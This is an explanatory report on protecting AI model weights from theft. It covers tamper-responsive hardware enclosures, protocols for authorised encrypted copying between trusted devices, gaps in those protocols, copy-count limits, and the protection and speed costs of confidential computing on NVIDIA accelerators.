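While the model is running, the accelerator's memory also holds readable weights, so erasing the key is not enough. Memory does not lose its contents the instant the power goes off, so the tamper response should overwrite them. In principle, an H100 with 80 GB of memory, writing at 3 TB per second, could overwrite all of it in about 27 milliseconds. The container would need enough stored energy to do this if the attacker had cut the power.

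The owner also needs to know about the break-in, or they might load the weights again into a modified machine. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that staff investigate any machine that misses one. This is more reliable than an alarm message, which an attacker can block by cutting the network cable. Cutting the cable would also stop the "all OK" signal, so staff would still investigate. As with attestation, the device would have to sign each signal and include new data in it. Erasing the device identity key as well would prevent the opened machine from passing attestation later.

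Disabling the chip serves a different purpose, which is to stop somebody from using the accelerator after removing its controls. That matters for a treaty or an export rule. Petrie and Aarne describe three methods:

- Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through critical circuits. Engineers could add these to existing designs without changing the accelerator's main chip.
- Thousands or millions of antifuses, which are tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, could leave the chip unable to work. The chip's designer would have to build them in from the start.
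- Nanothermite, a reactive material on the chip's surface, could burn out critical parts when an electrical pulse ignites it. This is the most experimental of the three.

Losing a PUF key disables an accelerator only if the chip cannot run without the data the key unlocks, such as its firmware. One employee of the manufacturer could make every disabled chip usable again by leaking a readable copy of that firmware. But the leak would not reveal any weights whose keys the container had erased. For an owner who only wants to prevent copying, disabling the chip as well adds little protection and makes a false alarm much more expensive.

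### What the certificates show

FIPS 140-3 is the American government standard for testing the sealed devices that protect cryptographic keys. It has four levels. Level 1 requires little physical protection beyond production-quality parts. Level 2 requires features that reveal tampering, such as seals or coatings that show damage. At Level 3, the device must have a strong enclosure and erase its secrets if someone opens a cover or door. At Level 4, the device must detect attempts to get in from any direction, and either withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures or respond to them safely.

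In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top FIPS 140 rating, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. This is encouraging but fairly limited evidence, since neither company publishes much about how its protections work, and an intelligence agency that had broken one would have no reason to announce it.

Petrie and Aarne note that researchers did break an older IBM device, the 4758. It held the top rating under an earlier version of the standard, but in 2001 researchers at Cambridge University extracted a key without opening it, by exploiting a flaw in the commands that its software accepted. A badly designed interlock could fail in the same way.

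FIPS 140-3 is also a poor guide to how well a container would resist the most capable states because, as Gekker and colleagues point out, its designers did not explicitly have such attackers in mind. They want a stricter specification that combines active tamper detection and key erasure with defences against attacks that exploit power use and electromagnetic signals. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say it is hard to estimate what each additional break-in would cost. That cost matters a great deal for a treaty, but less for a model so valuable that a state would pay almost anything for one copy.

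In mid-2026, Gekker and colleagues reported estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against state-level attackers needs another 18 months to 4 years of development. That would mean between early 2028 and mid-2030. Only the shorter estimate would meet the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. The estimates come from companies with a stake in the technology, and they cover only tamper resistance. A complete secure weight module would also need its new accelerator.

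*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. O'Gara and colleagues write that much of the research on hardware security concerns smart cards and small controllers, which use very little power, and that nobody has extensively tested the existing protections on AI training chips. Attackers' tools are improving, and some are getting cheaper, including electron microscopes that can image a chip's circuits and focused ion beams that can alter them.

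### Chip, tray or rack

A designer also has to decide how much to enclose. The table compares three sizes, assuming that each accelerator has 80 GB of memory, like an H100, and, for illustration, that 5 per cent fail each year.

| Container | Accelerators | Share of the 1 TB model that its memory could hold | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 8% | 5% |
| Tray | 8 | 64% | 34% |
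| Rack | 72 | All of it, several times over | 97.5% |

A small container limits what an attacker gains from a single break-in, if it doesn't also hold a key to the rest of the model. Petrie and Aarne add that manufacturers could install a chip-sized container early in the supply chain, and that tampering with the circuits inside would probably take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam. But a chip-sized container has to fit its particular chip closely, and traffic between accelerators needs encryption because it leaves the container.

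Larger containers are easier to design because they can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack, but they have much more wall to protect. A rack 2.2 metres tall, 0.6 metres wide and 1.2 metres deep has a surface area of about 9.4 square metres, roughly 560 times the area of the film that Garb and colleagues describe. Measuring 560 such films one after another, at 50 milliseconds each, would take 28 seconds, so a rack would need many measuring circuits working in parallel.

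Petrie and Aarne mention a whole data centre as the extreme case of a container. A building can have guards and alarms, but the draft SL5 standard adopts American government rules that allow 5 minutes to respond to an alarm where sensitive material is stored in the open, and 15 minutes where it is locked away. Both limits are far longer than a ten-second transfer. Guards are more useful for denying an intruder the hours needed to work on a smaller container inside.

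Heat is the hardest practical problem. A single Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, so 72 of them would produce about 86 kilowatts. The wall can go between the chip and its cooler, but it must then be very thin and conduct heat very well. Garb and colleagues' film would be a poor choice for this because it is partly plastic, which conducts heat badly. The wall can instead go around both the chip and the cooler, but the heat still has to get through it.

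Air cooling requires openings in the container. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path inside, with radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, which the NVL72 rack already uses, the pipes could pass through the wall behind a similar protective layer, or the liquid could stay in a closed loop inside the container and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. The closed loop looks safer because no coolant has to cross the wall, but the extra step makes cooling somewhat less effective. Power and data cables still have to pass through the wall in either case.

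**Repairs** conflict with security, because Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody ever open a container once it is sealed. At the assumed failure rate of 5 per cent a year, an operator could expect to lose three or four of the 72 accelerators annually, and the chance that all of them last the year is about 2.5 per cent. One solution is to install spares. If failures are independent and the operator needs only 65 of the 72 to work, the sealed rack has about a 97 per cent chance of lasting a year. Over three years, it would lose about ten accelerators on average, which is more than the seven spares could cover. Cables, pumps and power supplies fail too, so designers would want to keep as many of these as possible outside the container.

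Whether spares are practical also depends on how the accelerators are connected. In the NVL72, they communicate through central switches, so the rest can keep working fairly easily if one fails. Google's TPUs are connected in a grid, and Petrie and Aarne expect that a single failure there would make it difficult to route data.

Staff can open a rack for repairs without exposing the weights if they erase the keys and memory first. But a technician could leave a probe behind and use it to collect the weights after the owner reloads them. Petrie and Aarne want maintenance rules that prevent people from using repairs as cover for tampering. The draft SL5 standard requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the areas that hold these machines. If a repair damaged the film in a container's PUF wall, the container would probably need a new film and a new key.

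## How do two trusted devices make an authorised copy?

Before an interlock can send the weights to a second data centre, the sending and receiving devices must agree on a session key. Petrie and Aarne outline a procedure for this, called encrypted cluster formation, which so far exists only on paper. It is mainly meant to link accelerators working on the same job, but it would also suit a file transfer.

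### Seven steps, one source and two recipients

Suppose device A holds the 1 TB model and the owner wants copies on devices B and C. Each device is a sealed container with an interlock, a guarantee processor and its own private key. The matching public keys are available to the other devices.

1. The owner's software declares which devices may send data to which. Here the list has two entries, A to B and A to C. The entries are one-way, so they do not allow B to send anything to C.
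2. A's guarantee processor reads the list and picks out the devices that A has to send to.
3. A's guarantee processor gets the public keys of B and C. It can ask an outside approval service, which returns the keys with a signed certificate and may limit how much A sends or for how long. Alternatively, it can look up the keys in a table stored on the device.
4. A's guarantee processor generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption engine on A's outgoing path.
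5. It encrypts the session key once with B's public key and once with C's, and sends each device its own version.
6. B and C recover the session key with their private keys. They can also check that A has approval to send to them, for instance by examining the certificate from step 3.
7. B and C load the session key into the decryption engines on their incoming paths, and A sends the file.

A encrypts the file only once, because B and C have the same session key. An ordinary network switch can duplicate the encrypted stream without being able to read it, so at 100 GB/s both copies could arrive in about 10 seconds. Some switches also do arithmetic on the data passing through them, such as adding up results from many accelerators. Petrie and Aarne note that such a switch would have to be a trusted device itself, since it must decrypt the data first.

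If the decryption engine in step 7 sat at the edge of the building, the host computer would receive readable weights. The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues therefore requires two layers of encryption. One protects the links between accelerators, and the other keeps data encrypted from its origin until it is beyond the host's reach. Suitable engines already exist. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes AI chips from the British company Graphcore with built-in engines that encrypt and decrypt at the full speed of the PCIe link.

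The local table in step 3 needs no outside connection, but nobody outside learns of the copy. An approval service can record every transfer, though who should run it is a separate problem. Petrie and Aarne expect the accelerator's manufacturer to supply the local table. For a treaty, they suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so others can check that the tables agree.

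### How AES-GCM protects a terabyte

The protocol uses AES-GCM, which keeps data secret and lets the recipient detect any change. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) sets out the US government's rules for AES-GCM.

A's engine encrypts the data in blocks of 16 bytes. For each block, it appends a 4-byte counter, which goes up by one each time, to a 12-byte number called the nonce. It scrambles the result with AES and the session key, then combines the scrambled value with the block using XOR, which flips some of the block's bits. B has the same key and receives the nonce, which does not have to be secret, so it can generate the same scrambled values and flip the bits back.

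To detect changes, the engine derives a second secret number, H, from the session key. It works through the encrypted blocks one at a time, combining each with a running value and multiplying the result by H in a form of finite arithmetic. It then encrypts the final value to produce a tag of up to 16 bytes. B repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two tags differ. The tag can also cover labels that A sends unencrypted, such as the model's version and each message's position in the file. Covering the position stops an attacker from swapping two messages unnoticed.

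The four-byte counter has 2^32 values, which limits a message to about 4.3 billion blocks of 16 bytes, or 64 GiB (68.7 GB), because a longer message would reuse counter values. Dworkin's exact limit is 2^39 − 256 bits, which is two blocks less. The 1 TB file is about 14.55 times this size, so A has to split it into at least 15 messages, each with its own nonce.

In practice, A would probably use far smaller messages. B should not use any data before checking its tag, so with the largest messages it would have to buffer 68.7 GB at a time, and A would have to resend all of it if a single bit were damaged. Messages of 1 MB would be much easier to handle, and although there would be a million of them, their tags would add only 16 MB to the transfer.

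A nonce must never repeat under the same key. If A encrypted two messages with the same nonce, the scrambled values would be identical, and an eavesdropper could cancel them out by combining the two encrypted messages. The result would show where the original messages differ. Anyone who had one of them, such as a leaked older version of the model, could then work out the other.

A repeated nonce can also reveal H, which would let the attacker forge tags. Knowing H does not reveal the AES key, so messages with other nonces would stay secret. Petrie and Aarne therefore overstate the danger slightly when they describe it as an attacker inferring the secret key. Even so, Dworkin considers the rule against repetition almost as important as keeping the key secret.

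The simplest way to follow the rule is to build each nonce from a device number and a message counter. If A lost power and its counter went back to zero, it would repeat old nonces, but the new random session key in step 4 makes this harmless. Using one key for all recipients can also lead to repeated nonces. If A had two network cards that each counted messages from zero, they would soon use the same nonce for different data, so each card would need its own number in the nonce.

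Random nonces avoid the need for a counter, and many systems use them, according to Gueron's draft on improving AES-GCM. However, the chance of an accidental repeat grows with the number of messages, so a device can send only about 4 billion messages per key if it is to stay within Dworkin's limit on that chance. That is plenty for one file, but an interlock that encrypted constant traffic at 100 GB/s in 4 KB packets would reach the limit in about three minutes, so a counter is the better choice there.

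In Graphcore's design, the software that prepares the AI program assigns the nonces, which keeps the hardware simple. An interlock should choose its own nonces, because it has to protect the weights even from software on the host. The IRTF, a research body that works alongside the internet's standards organisation, points to a variant called AES-GCM-SIV that tolerates some repeated nonces. But the sender has to process a whole message before encrypting the first block, which makes this variant awkward for a fast stream.

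### One key per source or one per pair

Petrie and Aarne give each source one session key, rather than a separate key for every pair of devices, because AI workloads often send the same data to many devices. The table assumes that 1,000 devices all communicate with each other and that each pair uses one key in both directions.

| | One key per source | One key per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Session keys in the cluster | 1,000 | 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 |
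| Session keys on each device | 1,000 | 999 |
| Times A encrypts the file for B and C | Once | Twice |
| Traffic that a compromised B could read | Everything in the cluster | Only traffic to and from B |
| Could B pose as A when sending to C? | Yes | No |

Using one key per source reduces the amount of data each source has to encrypt and send. With separate keys for B and C, A would have to send them different streams, which would take 20 seconds through a single 100 GB/s card instead of 10. Despite the difference in the first row, each device has to store about a thousand keys either way. The amount of public-key encryption is also the same, because each source still has to encrypt its session key separately for 999 recipients.

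Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker who takes over one device can use the source keys stored there to decrypt those sources' messages or forge new ones. In the example cluster, this would expose all the traffic. With one key per pair of devices, the attacker would get 999 of the 499,500 keys, or 0.2 per cent.

When copying a model, however, using a separate key for each pair of devices does little to keep the weights secret. B is supposed to receive the whole file, so whoever takes over B gets the model either way. Separate keys help more against forgery. Without them, a compromised B with access to the network could use A's session key to send C altered weights that appear to come from A, perhaps with a hidden flaw.

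To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the source occasionally use its private key to sign a fingerprint of what it has sent. B does not have that key, so it could not forge the signature. They warn that lost packets would complicate the scheme. This is less of a problem for a file than for live traffic, because C can wait for missing pieces and check one signature over the whole file before loading the model.

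### Four gaps in the protocol

Petrie and Aarne want communication between devices to be confidential and authenticated, but the seven steps do not fully achieve this. The four gaps below are inferences from the steps as written, not findings by Petrie and Aarne. A finished design might well close them.

**Sender authentication.** The steps do not let B verify that the session key came from A, because anyone can carry out step 5 using B's public key, which is not secret. The optional certificate in step 6 shows that A may send to B, but an attacker could copy it and attach a different session key. This would not expose A's weights, but it could cause B to load a false model. If A signed the encrypted session key together with the identity numbers of both devices, B could detect the substitution.

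A knows that only the holder of B's private key can read the session key. But the key only identifies the device and does not show what software it is running. B might be running genuine but outdated firmware with a known flaw. The approval service could demand a recent attestation before approving the transfer, but the protocol does not require one, and the local table cannot provide it.

B does not contribute a fresh random number, so it cannot tell a new step 5 message from a recording. An attacker who had recorded an earlier transfer could replay it to make B load an outdated model. Dworkin requires strong protection against replayed keys because a device that encrypts with an old key might repeat its nonces. That danger doesn't arise here, because B only decrypts with A's session key. An expiry time on the certificate would help if B always checked it and had a reliable clock.

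An eavesdropper could store the encrypted file and both step 5 messages for years. If B's or C's private key later leaked, the eavesdropper could use it to recover the session key and decrypt the entire file. Each additional recipient therefore adds another key that must stay secret for as long as the model is valuable. The protocol lacks forward secrecy, which would prevent a leaked long-term key from exposing earlier traffic.

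### What TLS and SPDM do differently

The TLS protocol protects most web traffic. In version 1.3, each side generates a temporary key pair and sends the other its public half, called a key share. Each then combines its own private half with the other's public half, which gives both the same secret number without sending it over the network. They derive their session keys from this number. Once both sides have erased the temporary keys, an eavesdropper who recorded the traffic cannot decrypt it by later stealing a long-term key.

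Older versions of TLS also let one side choose a secret and encrypt it with the other's long-term public key, much as in step 5. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) lists the removal of this method among the main differences from version 1.2. The 2026 edition also forbids reusing a key share across connections.

In TLS, the server proves its identity by signing everything both sides have sent up to that point, including the new random numbers, so an old signature is not valid for a new connection. By default, only the server has to prove its identity. For a transfer of weights, A and B should both have to do so, and A should not send the weights until it has checked B's signature.

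TLS also limits how much data a single key may encrypt. It splits data into records of up to 16 KB, so the 1 TB file would need about 61 million records. *Limits on Key Usage*, which quotes the previous edition of the standard, gives a limit of about 24 million full-size AES-GCM records per key, so the transfer would need three keys in succession. The standard leaves a very wide safety margin, so exceeding the limit would not immediately expose the file, but changing keys twice in a terabyte adds almost no overhead. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments on SP 800-38D* (2026) proposes a variant of GCM with blocks twice as large, which should allow more data per key.

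TLS does not check firmware, and Rescorla leaves the interpretation of certificates to each application's designers. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) covers more because it is designed to authenticate hardware components. One device can request another's certificates and signed firmware fingerprints, and the two can then establish a session key.

SPDM is already used inside AI servers. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a processor and an Nvidia accelerator use it to agree on the key that encrypts the traffic between them. To attest itself, the accelerator signs a report that includes the verifier's random number. It signs with a key that it generated at start-up and certified with its device identity key. The verifier also checks that Nvidia has not revoked any of the certificates.

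The table compares the three protocols. The entries for the seven steps come from the analysis above, and those for TLS and SPDM assume that the designers turn on the optional checks.

| | Seven steps as written | TLS 1.3 | SPDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves who the sender is | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checks the recipient's firmware | No | No | Yes |
| Stops replay of an old exchange | No | Yes | Yes |
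| Protects recorded traffic if a long-term key leaks | No | Yes | Yes, if both sides use temporary keys |

In *Ascend-CC* (2024), a research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, the accelerator derives its temporary keys from a secret root key and the fingerprint of its firmware. A device with altered firmware would therefore produce different keys, and the exchange would fail.

Any protocol must tie the attestation to the key. Otherwise an attacker could forward a genuine attestation from B to A but insert their own key share into the exchange. A would then verify B but send the weights to the attacker's device. B usually prevents this by including its temporary public key in the attestation it signs.

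A better transfer could combine these parts. A would perform separate handshakes with B and C, check both attestations, and send the same random file key over each protected channel, so it would still encrypt the terabyte only once. A signature over the complete file would stop B from forging C's copy. This is a sketch based on the comparison above, and a real design would need a formal security analysis.

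### Recordings and quantum computers

Forward secrecy only helps while the key exchange remains secure. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods in common use today, including TLS's usual key shares. An eavesdropper could store the encrypted weights now and wait for such a machine. AES with a 256-bit key should remain safe, so only the small exchange that sets up the session key is exposed.

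Petrie and Aarne say that the guarantee processor's public-key methods should ideally resist quantum attacks. Dalrymple recommends building the best available hardware for quantum-resistant methods into the devices from the start, because owners may need it before the devices wear out. This seems sensible, since replacing an encryption circuit inside a sealed container is much harder than updating a web server.

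Step 5 would be fairly easy to adapt to resist quantum attacks. A key-encapsulation mechanism (KEM) uses the recipient's public key to create a random secret and an encrypted version that only the recipient can open. Quantum-resistant KEMs already exist, and Rescorla's 2026 edition of TLS uses more general wording to allow for them. The IETF's *Transport Layer Security (tls) Internet Drafts* include a proposal for hybrid key exchange, in which both sides run an old and a new method together. An attacker would have to break both, which also guards against an undiscovered weakness in the newer method. The messages would grow to a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside a terabyte transfer.

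Upgrading signatures is less urgent in one respect, because forging one requires a quantum computer at the time of the handshake, so a recording made today does not help an attacker. But the manufacturer fixes the device's identity key in the hardware, where it may be used for a decade. If that key relied on an older method and somebody broke it, the owner could no longer trust the device's attestations, and a software update might not fix this.

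### Encryption does not count copies

After step 7, A, B and C each hold a readable copy of the model. Encryption has controlled who received the copies, but it does not stop B from acting as the source in another round of the protocol. If every device could make two further copies, one original would become 2,047 copies after ten rounds, even if every transfer were perfectly encrypted.

To set a limit, the owner first needs every recipient to follow the same rule as the source. Before sending anything, A has to check that B's guarantee processor will export the weights only under that rule. This is another reason to attest the firmware, because a public key doesn't show which rules a device enforces. A also has to send the rule with the weights, for example as one of the labels that the tag protects.

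The transfer scheme also needs a way to count copies. The simplest is an approval service that logs each transfer and refuses any more once the total reaches the limit. It needs to count only the devices that can decrypt the model, because extra copies of the encrypted file are harmless without a key. However, no transfer can go ahead while the service is unavailable. Schambach and colleagues have built a similar central service for running programs. It marks each protected virtual machine and its accelerators as attested, so that only one instance of that virtual machine can run.

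The devices could instead keep count of copies themselves. Suppose A starts with an allowance of ten copies, including its own. It could send B the model with an allowance of four and keep six. The total would remain ten however they divided their shares later. But the operator must not be able to restore A's memory from a backup made before the transfer, or A would have ten again. The device therefore needs a counter in secure memory that can move in only one direction. Petrie and Aarne mention a similar counter that stops a device from accepting old firmware.

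Dalrymple applies this idea on a much larger scale. He imagines a fixed supply of digital tokens, perhaps 50,000 worldwide, that owners could bid for and trade like taxi licences. In his example, the tokens limit how many advanced AI agents can run at once rather than how many copies of a file can exist, but either limit needs tokens that nobody can duplicate.

A third option is to limit which devices can take part. O'Gara and colleagues discuss the "fixed set", a group of chips that is chosen in advance and has limited bandwidth to the outside. If only 72 devices can decrypt the model, there can be at most 72 usable copies, and no one has to log each transfer. This is simpler and probably more robust than a counter, but the owner has to change the group whenever a device fails or the data centre expands.

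The replay problem could undermine all of these counts except the fixed set. Suppose B's operator records the original transfer, and B later deletes the model so the owner can give B's place in the total to another device. The operator could then replay the recording to B. Under the seven steps as written, B would recover the old session key and decrypt the file again without contacting A or the approval service. The log would show one copy fewer than existed. Using new temporary keys for each transfer would prevent this, provided B had erased the old ones.

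### Turning a copy into a move

Sometimes an owner wants to move the model instead of copying it, so that A no longer has it once B does. Networks can only copy data, so A must also delete its weights. If A deletes them before B can run the model and the transfer fails, the model may be lost. If A waits until B can run the model, two usable copies exist for a while, and an operator could keep both by cutting A's connection before it receives the instruction to delete.

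One solution relies on B's guarantee processor to withhold the key. Like the improved handshake, this sequence is a sketch and not part of Petrie and Aarne's protocol:

1. A sends the encrypted file and its key. B's guarantee processor stores the key but does not yet load it into the decryption engine.
2. B checks that the file is complete and sends A a signed receipt.
3. A permanently records that it has given up the model, then erases the weights and every key that could recover them.
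4. A sends B a signed statement that it has done so. Only then does B's guarantee processor load the key.

If the final message goes missing, A can sign and send it again. The two devices can never both run the model at the same time, although for a short time neither can. If B broke down during that time, the owner would need a backup, which would also have to count towards the limit.

The signed statement in step 4 is an attested deletion. It is harder to trust than an ordinary attestation, which describes what a device is running now, because it also depends on what happened earlier. The weights may have passed through the accelerator's memory, the host's memory, disks and saved snapshots. The guarantee processor can account for all of these only if the weights never left the container in readable form. In that case, the same erasure that follows a break-in is enough.

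Even a truthful statement cannot rule out an earlier theft. If someone had already read the weights through a probe or a software flaw, they would still have the model after A deleted everything it held. B's owner therefore relies on A's container, firmware and keys having stayed secure the whole time A held the weights.

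## How much of this can be bought today?

Servers on sale today can hide a model's weights from the operating system and administrator, and the weights' owner can withhold the decryption key until the hardware passes a check. This protects mainly against software attacks. According to Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard, makers of commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise.

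### What confidential mode protects

Running a model confidentially usually takes two TEEs, one on the server's main processor and one on the accelerator. Either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP provides the first. Both protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer running on a physical server. NVIDIA supplies the second, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on the Hopper, Blackwell and new Rubin generations of its accelerators.

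The protected virtual machine decrypts the weights, then re-encrypts them to send over PCIe to the accelerator, which decrypts them again. Because the accelerator cannot access the virtual machine's protected memory, the encrypted data passes through a staging area in ordinary memory, where the host can see only ciphertext. Intel and AMD have designed extensions that would remove this staging step, but Schambach and colleagues report that NVIDIA did not yet support them.

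| Where the weights or data are | Protection |
|---|---|
| Main processor's memory | The processor encrypts it |
| PCIe link, including commands to the accelerator | Encrypted |
| NVLink between accelerators | Encrypted on Blackwell |
| Accelerator's own memory | A hardware firewall; NVIDIA documents encryption for some Blackwell products |
| Network links between applications | Outside the TEE; the applications must encrypt them |

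Published descriptions differ on whether the accelerator's own memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that weights stay encrypted there, but their list of the four things that confidential mode encrypts does not include memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a protected region of accelerator memory behind hardware firewalls, with data decrypted as it is loaded. According to NVIDIA's release notes, Blackwell's single-accelerator mode encrypts traffic between the chip and "external video memory DRAM".

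That wording fits cards whose memory chips are mounted separately on the circuit board better than it fits the B200, whose memory is stacked in the same package as the processor. Hopper accelerators and the B200 most likely hold the weights unencrypted behind a firewall. The firewall stops the host's software, but it would not stop someone who got a probe onto the connection between the chip and its memory.

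Confidential mode can now span several accelerators. NVIDIA has made an eight-accelerator mode for Hopper generally available, and Asad and Grunseid ran eight B200s together with encrypted NVLink. Each B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so eight have 1,464 GB, which is enough to hold the 1 TB model and leave about 460 GB for the data it works on. NVIDIA advertises protection across a rack of 72 Rubin accelerators, and Supermicro's *Secure AI* markets racks of 72 Blackwell Ultra accelerators with confidential computing.

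Connecting several protected servers is harder. In large clusters, network cards normally read and write accelerator memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks this. Data for another server has to go through the main processor at each end, over the slow encrypted path. They did not measure the resulting slowdown, but it probably matters most for training, which can use thousands of accelerators.

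### Releasing the key to a customer's machine

Suppose a developer wants a customer to run the 1 TB model on the customer's own server without being able to copy it. The developer can send the encrypted file by any route and withhold the key.

First, the developer has to decide which software may have the key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls for a general-purpose loader. This small program decrypts and runs a model but contains no secrets of its own, so all parties can inspect its source code. They can also each compile it and check that they get identical files, which shows that nobody added anything during compilation. The developer then adds the file's fingerprint to its list of expected values.

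NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* sets out a release procedure in seven steps. Combined with Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, and with Schambach and colleagues' account of how the accelerator proves itself, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The customer's server starts the protected virtual machine. The main processor records fingerprints of the software it loads, and each accelerator does the same for its firmware.
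2. The loader contacts the developer's key service, which replies with a challenge containing a fresh random number.
3. Software in the virtual machine collects signed reports from the processor and the accelerators. The evidence also includes a temporary public key, whose private half stays inside.
4. An attestation service checks the signatures, makes sure that nobody has revoked the certificates, and compares every fingerprint with its expected value. For the accelerators, these values come from files that NVIDIA publishes for each version of its driver and firmware.
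5. If everything matches, the attestation service approves the request. The key service encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it.
6. The loader decrypts the weights inside the virtual machine and passes them to the accelerators over the encrypted link.

The check is quick. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 attestations on a server with an Intel processor and one H200, a Hopper accelerator. They ran the checking service on the same server to exclude network delays.

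Loading the model takes longer with encryption. Each of the eight accelerators needs 125 GB of weights, and Asad and Grunseid give two speeds for the encrypted PCIe link without explaining the difference. If all eight links ran at once, loading would take 12.5 seconds at about 10 GB/s or 36 seconds at 3.5 GB/s, compared with about 2.4 seconds without encryption. A customer who loads the model once a week will hardly notice the delay.

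Now suppose the customer's technician adds a line to the loader that saves the decrypted weights to disk. The loader's fingerprint no longer matches, so the attestation service refuses approval, even though the processor, accelerators and firmware are all genuine and pass their checks. The key service then doesn't send the key, and the customer can't decrypt the terabyte of data.

The request for the key also fails if the customer installs a harmless software update before the developer has added its fingerprint to the list. This gives the developer an incentive to loosen the check, which can defeat its purpose. Schambach and colleagues skipped any fingerprint for which their prototype's checking software had no expected value, because the software did not fully support the H200. That was reasonable in a speed test, but in a real deployment it could let through firmware that nobody had approved.

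Genuine but outdated firmware with a known flaw could also pass the check, because the checker looks up the expected values for whichever version the accelerator reports. The developer therefore needs a rule about which versions are acceptable, as well as a list of fingerprints.

### After the key has arrived

Attestation keeps out the host, but some administrators have access inside the protected virtual machine. Many operators manage their servers with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that its administrator can open a command line inside the virtual machine and read what is there. They address this by releasing keys only to a particular program after a further check on it, and by disabling the functions that copy out its memory. The extra check took about 0.015 seconds. NVIDIA's architecture reduces the same risk by using a minimal operating system inside the virtual machine,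 but NVIDIA says the architecture does not cover flaws in the approved program itself.

The machine can also change after it has passed. Microsoft's September 2026 guidance, *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, recommends treating the release as a lease. The machine must keep supplying fresh evidence, and the lease expires when the evidence no longer matches the approved state. This limits how long an altered machine can keep using the model. Microsoft also notes that a site without an internet connection can't rely on live revocation, so it needs a local way to check and enforce the rules.

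Microsoft wants a check on where the model came from, separate from the check on the machine, because someone could poison the model without compromising the machine, or the reverse. The machine check protects the developer's weights from the customer. The check on the model's origin is more for the customer, who is about to give an outside model access to private data.

### What it costs in speed

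Asad and Grunseid published the most detailed measurements for Blackwell in June 2026. They used a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s, and ran each test with protection on and off, with the same disks and accelerators. Judging by its name, their employer, Confidential.ai, has an interest in the result, but they report unfavourable figures as well as favourable ones. They measured speed but did not test whether the protection works.

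The paper attributes the slowdown to two causes. The first is that the processor has to encrypt every command it sends to the accelerator. Sending one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, or about 12 microseconds longer. These delays add up because a model may need nearly 200 commands to produce each token. In a test of Qwen3.5-9B with the serving program vLLM, the time per step rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds with protection on. Dividing the extra 2.28 milliseconds by 12 microseconds gives 190 commands, close to the 185 or so that the program was expected to send.

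Software can remove most of this slowdown by recording the whole sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single instruction. In a stripped-down test program, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the commands one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it replayed a recording.

The second cause is encryption on NVLink, which software cannot remove. It reduced the bandwidth between accelerators by 10 to 18 per cent and made small messages take about four times as long. The accelerators exchange much more data while processing a prompt than while generating the answer, so protection causes a larger proportional slowdown when answers are short.

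| Accelerators | Model and task | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% less output |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Typically about 1% or less; 6.5% at worst |
| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% less output |
| 8 B200s | The same model and task | 2.8–3.6% less output |
| 8 B200s | The same model, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% less output |
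| 8 B200s | Training a model with 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13% more time per step |
| 8 B200s | The same, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

Asad and Grunseid summarise the overhead of running a model as 1 to 3 per cent "when the stack is configured correctly". In the standard software, however, the accelerator waits after every step while the processor collects the latest token over the encrypted link. They fixed this by moving the collection into the background, but they say this change is not yet standard in the programs most people use. A customer who installs the ordinary version on a single accelerator may lose a third of its output. Their summary for training, 10 to 13 per cent, also leaves out their own result with 8-bit numbers.

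The encryption overhead also depends on how the operator divides the model. With MiniMax-M2.7 split so that two accelerators shared part of each layer's work, the overhead rose from 9 per cent for prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5 per cent for prompts of 32,000. With Qwen3.5-397B, divided in a way that avoids this sharing, it fell from 11.1 to 1.9 per cent over the same range. The comparison is loose because the models and the numbers of accelerators differ, but the opposite trends fit the explanation. Using fewer accelerators can also reduce the overhead. Four B200s produced 94 per cent as much output from MiniMax-M2.7 as eight did, and lost less of it to encryption.

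NVIDIA reports minimal overheads from its own tests of Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell, consistent with the well-tuned results. NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* dates the post about those tests to July 2026.

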